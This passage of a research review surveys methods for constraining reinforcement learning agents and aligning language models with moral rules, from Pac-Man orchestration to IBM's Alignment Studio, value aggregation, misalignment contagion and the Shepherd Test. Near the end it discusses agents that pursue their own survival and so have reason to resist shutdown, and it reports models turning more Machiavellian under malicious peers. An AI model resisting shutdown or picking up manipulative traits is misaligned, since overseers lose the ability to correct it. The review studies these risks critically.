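A threshold like this makes λ hard to set. A user who chose 0.2 might expect a little caution and would get none. The same λ can also have different effects in different tasks, because its effect depends on the size of the learned rewards, which inverse reinforcement learning does not determine well. Noothigattu and colleagues tested their algorithm on demonstrations by the reward policy. They report that the recovered weights lead to almost the same best policy as the true ones, but after the same rescaling, winning is worth about 122 points instead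 of 500. If the ghost penalty had come out half as large, the break-even point in the calculation above would have been 0.30 instead of 0.18.

In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) object that orchestration needs someone to specify this weight, and propose learning it instead. Their method first infers a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. It then trains one agent on a weighted sum of these functions and the task reward, pausing periodically to ask an expert which of two recorded runs is better. Each answer updates a probability distribution over the weights, and training continues with the mean of this distribution.

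They tried this in a small grid world where an agent can rescue six people or spend its time at a fire extinguisher. The simulated expert put rescues first. After 25 comparisons, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. A standard method that learns a single reward from comparisons alone used 1,000 comparisons. Its agent saved 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher.

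Noothigattu and colleagues partly address this in the original paper by suggesting that λ be learned from demonstrations. A user can also find the threshold by trial, because a new λ requires retraining only the orchestrator, not the two policies. Peschl and colleagues concede that combining rewards comes "at the cost of interpretability". Their method still relies on one expert to answer the questions, and when they made 10% of the answers random, the agent matched the intended priorities much less closely.

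*MORAL* has a clearer advantage when the person adjusting the agent wants it to misbehave. In another test, two sets of demonstrations differed on whether to help people or clean floors, but both avoided breaking vases. Peschl and colleagues then gave answers that always favored the run with more broken vases, and the agent still learned to break fewer. This works only if every reward function in the mixture leads to safe behavior, and the test left out the task reward. With orchestration, anyone who can set λ to 0 can switch the constraint off.

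### Is the constrained policy ethical?

A more basic objection concerns what the agent has learned. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, draw on the philosophical study of what moral, legal, prudential and other standards have in common. They argue that moral terms apply to a reinforcement learning agent only if it has a separate reward function that represents morality. A policy then counts as moral if it scores highest on that function, much as it counts as rational if it best serves the agent's own goals.

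The constraint reward in the Pac-Man test does not meet this condition, because it penalizes eating ghosts but also rewards eating dots and winning. Knoks and Slavkovik think it represents neither morality nor self-interest, so there is no principled basis for calling the resulting behavior moral. They grant that Noothigattu and colleagues never call the constrained policy moral, but think the paper implies that it is. The paper's change of title supports their reading, since it went from "interpretable" learning in 2018 to teaching "ethical values" in 2019.

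Because both rewards include winning, the agent is still partly playing to win even at λ = 1. λ therefore does not simply set a trade-off between playing the game and obeying the constraint.

No reply by Noothigattu and colleagues has been found, but one could be based on their published weights. The ghost penalty makes up 77% of the total absolute weight and winning only 4%, so the constraint dominates the mixture. Knoks and Slavkovik misprint the weight for winning as 0.5507 instead of 0.05507, which makes the mixture look more even than it is. The game goals are also useful in the constrained policy, because an agent trained only on the ghost penalty would have no reason to prefer clearing the maze to hiding in a corner or getting caught.

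A designer could go further and remove the other three terms from the constraint reward, leaving the game's goals to the reward policy. That would answer much of the objection in Pac-Man, where the features have obvious meanings. But someone would have to decide which features are moral, and they couldn't determine that from demonstrations. For example, a driver may brake gently out of concern for the passengers or to save fuel.

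The claim to transparency has a similar gap. An observer can see that the constrained policy is acting and, because the orchestrator is so simple, that the agent switched to it because a scared ghost was near. Neither fact explains why the action is acceptable. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of someone who breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child, where the child's danger explains why the choice is right. "The constrained policy scored higher" is not a reason of that kind. The large negative weight on eating ghosts comes closer, since it at least identifies what the agent is avoiding. If a dozen constraints were merged into one policy, an observer would not know which of them was at stake.

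### Newer designs

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that Pac-Man has since become a common test for agents that follow norms. In orchestration, a large enough reward can outweigh any constraint, and several newer methods change this.

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) separates mandatory rules, which people write down, from social norms, which the agent learns from data. If the agent chooses an action that breaks a written rule, the system carries out the closest permitted action instead. The agent can break a social norm, but doing so lowers its "reputation", a number between 0 and 1. A lowered reputation reduces the agent's later rewards until it has behaved well for a while.

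They tested this on a simulated car crossing a junction, where simulated human drivers took 217 to 225 time steps. An agent with only the written rules accelerated aggressively and finished in about 150 steps. An agent with only the learned norms drove through without stopping for other traffic. An agent with both finished in about 225 steps, and its driving was statistically indistinguishable from the human data.

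The designer still has to choose how quickly the reputation recovers, and two of the three recovery rates that Varys and colleagues tried let the agent drive too fast. But this rate is easier to tune than λ. Slower recovery makes violations less rewarding without lowering the return of a policy that commits none, so the designer can keep reducing the rate until the violations stop.

Another approach is to rank the values. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) give each value its own reward function and build an environment in which the agent is guaranteed to learn behavior that follows the ranking. In their example, a self-driving car has to respect safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own objective), and its behavior changes with the order of these values.

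Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this design to orchestration because the separate functions make it meaningful to speak of moral reasons. But they object that a fixed ranking applies in every situation, whereas a promise may matter more than someone's welfare in one case and less in another. They also doubt that achievement is a moral value, and the ranking can place it above values that are. Neufeld and colleagues warn that if every action carries some risk of breaking the top-ranked norm, an agent with a strict ranking may neglect its lower-ranked norms and its main task for a tiny reduction in that risk. They therefore let a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a slight loss on a higher one, which again requires someone to specify a trade-off.

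*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) contains the proposal closest to the original. Its orchestrator chooses between a policy that keeps to stable character traits, such as honesty, and one that aims for the best overall outcome. Before it chooses, a filter enforces the constraints the designers consider non-negotiable, so no setting of the orchestrator could override them. In Pac-Man, such a filter could block the move that eats a ghost at any value of λ, if someone had written that rule down. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest that the orchestrator could learn when to switch by interacting with other agents, but they have not built or tested the system.

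## Later work on language models and superintelligent agents

In the film and warfarin experiments, the agent chose from a fixed list of options, so it could give each one a constraint score. A language model composes its answers word by word, and a company that uses one may have hundreds of rules about what it should say. Since 2024 Bouneffouf has co-written several papers on this harder problem, mostly with colleagues at IBM. He is first author only of the work on superintelligent agents.

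### Turning a company's rules into training data

Developers usually train language models to avoid widely recognized harms such as hate speech. Bouneffouf and 18 co-authors argue in *Alignment Studio* (Achintalwar, Baldini et al., 2024) that this training can never cover the rules of every workplace. A grocery store may want its chatbot never to mention poisonous foods, while a medical chatbot should not treat the names of body parts as profanity. They designed a process that starts from an organization's written policy, which they illustrate with IBM's Business Conduct Guidelines, a 46-page document with 306 enforceable policies.

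The process has six steps:

1. Developers take topics, questions and answers, and highlighted cases from the document as seed examples.
2. Other language models write about 100,000 more examples from these seeds. After the developers remove malformed ones and set some aside for testing, about 76,000 remain.
3. Developers write scenarios that comply with a policy, violate it or leave the matter unclear, and language models add more for every policy. In one compliant scenario, a friend asks Asha about a confidential deal and she politely declines to answer.
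4. Developers build an ontology, a structured map of concepts, from the document and public databases. It supplies knowledge that the rules assume, such as which companies count as competitors, and helps the developers check that the examples cover every concept.
5. Developers fine-tune the model on the examples. They can also train a separate reward model for each value and weight the rewards by importance.
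6. Testers try to provoke violations and compare the tuned model's answers with the original's. If both fail, the model needs more or better data. If the original does better, the training may have done harm.

In the demonstration, Achintalwar and colleagues fine-tuned one of IBM's Granite models and let both the original and tuned versions look up relevant text. In one prompt, the user asked what insider information about IBM's new venture fund they could send to a brother with an AI startup. The original model defined inside information. The tuned model answered "None" and explained that employees must not share such information even with family.

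That is the intended effect, but the paper gives only a few such comparisons and no violation rates before and after training. The demonstration also used supervised fine-tuning, so it did not test the weighting of conflicting rules.

*Alignment Studio* combines the two approaches that Rossi and Mattei distinguished, because people write the rules and the model learns them from examples. Anyone can read the policy, but people have to test the model to find out how much of it the model has learned.

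### Choosing the scope of alignment

Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Scopes of Alignment*, extend the argument beyond company rules. The five authors, again including Bouneffouf, distinguish three dimensions of alignment:

| Dimension | What the developer decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | What the model should acquire | Knowledge, skills or behaviors |
| Transience | When it applies | In general ("semantic") or in a particular time, place or context ("episodic") |
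| Audience | Whom it serves | One person, a small group, a community or everyone |

They write that most of the literature covers only "mass semantic alignment for behaviors", or teaching a model general values for everyone. They cite one survey for this claim and acknowledge exceptions, such as work on personalized models. Common practice leaves out rules like a lawyer's duty to keep a client's incriminating conversations secret, or an employer's requirement that staff get approval before booking flights. Developers can train a general behavior into the model in advance, but a rule for one context has to take effect during use, perhaps through a small set of added weights.

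Varshney and colleagues recommend settling the scope before reconciling conflicting values, because a narrow scope may contain few conflicts. Their example of a mental health chatbot for China suggests a limit to this approach. The chatbot follows collectivist norms and may make its output accessible to a patient's family. Some patients there would want to keep a problem from their relatives, so narrowing the audience to one country does not resolve that conflict. The paper does not explain in detail how to choose a scope.

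### Combining models with different moral values

Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, propose a way to handle several values in one answer. Bouneffouf is the last of the ten authors. They fine-tuned five copies of Open Assistant, a language model with 12 billion parameters, each to respect a different value from moral foundations theory in psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. For each value, a classifier estimated how well an answer respected it, and reinforcement learning used this estimate as the reward.

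When a user asks a question, all five models answer it. Another model, the aggregator, writes a single response from their answers and the user's "moral profile", a list of numbers showing how strongly the user holds each value. The profile is an input, like σ_online and λ in the earlier work, but the aggregator learns from examples how to apply it. *Alignment Studio* cites this research as a way to infer the importance of each value from context, although the published method takes the profile as given.

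The examples came from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of about 114,000 prompts and replies with moral labels and human-revised answers. Dognin and colleagues trained the aggregator on 91,000 of them. They also took the moral profiles from the corpus, so the experiment did not test whether real users can describe their values in numbers.

On 5,000 new questions, the average probability that an answer respected the chosen value rose from 74.7% to 96.7% for care, and from 74.4% to 98.2% for loyalty. Fairness had the smallest rise, from 85.2% to 92.4%. The classifiers that estimated these probabilities also supplied the training reward, so the gains may not match people's judgment of the answers.

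Dognin and colleagues compared the full system with the original Open Assistant and two Llama 2 models, using ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Their system tended to score highest, but they had trained it on the corpus's answers and given the Llama models only a few examples in their prompts. A fairer comparison would have included a single model fine-tuned on the same answers. When a Llama model combined the five moral models' answers without such training, it scored lowest, so the training probably contributed more than the moral models did.

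*ComVas*, a 2024 conference paper by Padhi, Dognin and colleagues, presents a related system for end users. Dognin's team published another conference paper, *Contextual Value Alignment*, in 2025, according to dblp.

### Fusing moral claims

Bouneffouf continued this line of work in 2026 with Yuanhong Wu and D. Frank Hsu of Fordham University in *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-agent system and Combinatorial Fusion*. Their system breaks the answers of five models into single moral claims, and a classifier scores each claim on five values. The system then combines the scores or rankings to select a claim, which a language model turns into an answer.

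A follow-up paper, *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu, 2026), uses pairs of claims and repeats the combination in up to six layers. Each layer turns five sets of scores into 104 combinations and keeps five that differ strongly from the rest. The table shows results on the corpus's test questions, measured by BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare an answer's meaning with that of the reference.

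| System | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Best single moral model (loyalty) | 0.8663 |
| Best version of Dognin and colleagues' 2025 system | 0.8754 |
| First fusion system | 0.8849 |
| Follow-up with a random pair of claims | 0.8827 |
| Follow-up with one layer | 0.9007 |
| Follow-up with several layers | 0.9098 |

The first system's score is too favorable because it kept the candidate claims closest to the human answer, which would not be available in real use. The follow-up describes a selection rule that does not need that answer. But even a random pair of claims beat the 2025 system, so part of the improvement comes from giving short answers like those in the corpus. Choosing the pair by fusion adds another 0.027. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they used one automatic metric and that human evaluation will be essential.

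More layers do not always help. In a separate test of whether an action is clearly wrong, the best single model was right 89.7% of the time, the best first-layer combination 93.3%, and the final result after three layers 92.2%.

The fusion systems also drop the moral profile. Where they weight the values, the weights depend on "cognitive diversity", a statistical measure of how much the sets of scores differ, so a user cannot ask for more weight on fairness. The measure can also miss moral disagreement. If two claims score 0.9 and 0.1 on care but 0.1 and 0.9 on loyalty, the two values favor opposite claims. Their diversity is still zero, because the formula compares the highest score in each set, then the lowest, regardless of which claim received it. The follow-up stops adding layers when diversity falls below 0.05, so it could stop while the values still conflict.

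In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) independently argue that any method for combining moral views must take the situation into account. For example, judging an action by its consequences requires being able to predict them. They show that accounting for such factors can violate the weak Pareto principle, under which an action that is better than another according to every moral theory should also be better in the combined judgment.

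For example, suppose action A scores 0.9 and action B scores 0.8 under a theory about outcomes, while they score 0.3 and 0.2 under a theory about duties. A scores higher under both theories. But if A's effects are hard to predict, the outcome theory might get a weight of only 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, with the remaining weight going to the duty theory. The totals are then 0.42 for A and 0.68 for B. Szabo and Modgil regard the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. A fixed moral profile would avoid the reversal, but it would ignore how reliable each theory is in the case at hand.

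### When models influence one another

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), Bouneffouf and five co-authors study what happens to a model's values when it interacts with other models. They had groups of three models play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. In each of five rounds, the models talked and then chose their moves. Before and after the game, the models answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits.

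The table shows the change in Machiavellianism, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a player with a neutral persona. In the mixed games, one opponent had instructions to be benevolent and the other to be malicious.

| Model | All players neutral | Mixed opponents | Instructions repeated | Instructions repeated and original traits reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
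| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.06 | +0.36 | +0.45 | +0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.09 | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The effect was large in two models and absent in the other two. Reminding a model of its instructions made matters worse in three of the four. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the instructions leaving out traits the model had from the start, such as agreeableness. The wording may also have contributed, since even the neutral persona begins "You are a competitive game player" and each reminder repeats that line.

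Their remedy is to identify the model's strongest traits before the game and, during play, add statements that express them, such as statements about treating people kindly. This doesn't require access to the model's internals. However, the statements come from the same collection as the test questions, so a model may score better partly because it has just read similar sentences. How often it betrays other players would be more independent evidence.

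### The Shepherd Test

In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) imagine a much greater difference in power, with an AI so intelligent that it relates to other agents as humans relate to animals, which people care for, control and sometimes eat. They published a revised version, *The Shepherd Test*, at the 2026 AAAI conference (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2026). In it, they cite both of the 2019 projects among methods for transferring human values to machines, and argue that such methods rarely address how a powerful AI should treat weaker agents.

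The proposed test would place a capable agent among weaker ones and observe whether it cares for them, controls them, uses them for its own ends and can justify its choices. In one example, a household robot shares a home with a cleaning robot, a toy robot that often malfunctions and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot earns rewards only for the state of the household, and no rule governs how it treats the other machines. It might help the toy, restrict the cleaning robot to save energy or keep the pet away from its charger.

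Some of these actions would be hard to interpret. The main robot might free a stuck cleaning robot out of care, or because it earns a reward when the floor gets cleaned. Charging the pet would be better evidence of care if it earned the main robot no reward.

A more serious problem with the 2025 version is that a regulator could not tell from a pass whether to trust the system or restrict it. To pass, an agent must score far above 0.5 on using others, controlling them and preserving itself, while showing a "bounded" amount of care. An agent that scores 0.9 on the first three and 0.5 on care could pass, while one that cares fully for others and scores 0.1 on the rest would fail. These criteria make sense if a pass is a warning of dangerous capability. But according to the same paper, an agent that passes would recognize the risk of "domesticating" humans and avoid it.

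The revision removes the pass mark, although it does not present this as a reply to critics. No one outside the group appears to have published a response to the test. The revised test scores care, manipulation, using others and the quality of ethical reasoning separately, so that people can compare the risks of different systems before deploying them. The revision also treats human behavior toward animals as a warning. These changes answer much of the objection, but a table in the revised paper still defines success as "alignment with human-animal dynamics". The ethical reasoning score needs particular caution, because an agent could give an excellent justification for harming others.

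Bouneffouf and colleagues conclude that regulation should cover how AI systems treat one another as well as how they treat people. They suggest certifying systems against standards of behavior and preventing any single AI from dominating the rest. They also want alignment research to move from controlling AI toward "moral agency", in which a system forms and regulates its own moral framework.

That goal could conflict with human control, especially since Bouneffouf and colleagues think a realistic test requires an agent that pursues its own survival. Such an agent has a reason to resist shutdown. They point to research on corrigibility, which aims to make AI systems accept correction, but propose no mechanism of their own. Neither version reports an experiment, but the researchers suggest starting with simple simulated worlds in which a strong agent has power over weaker ones.
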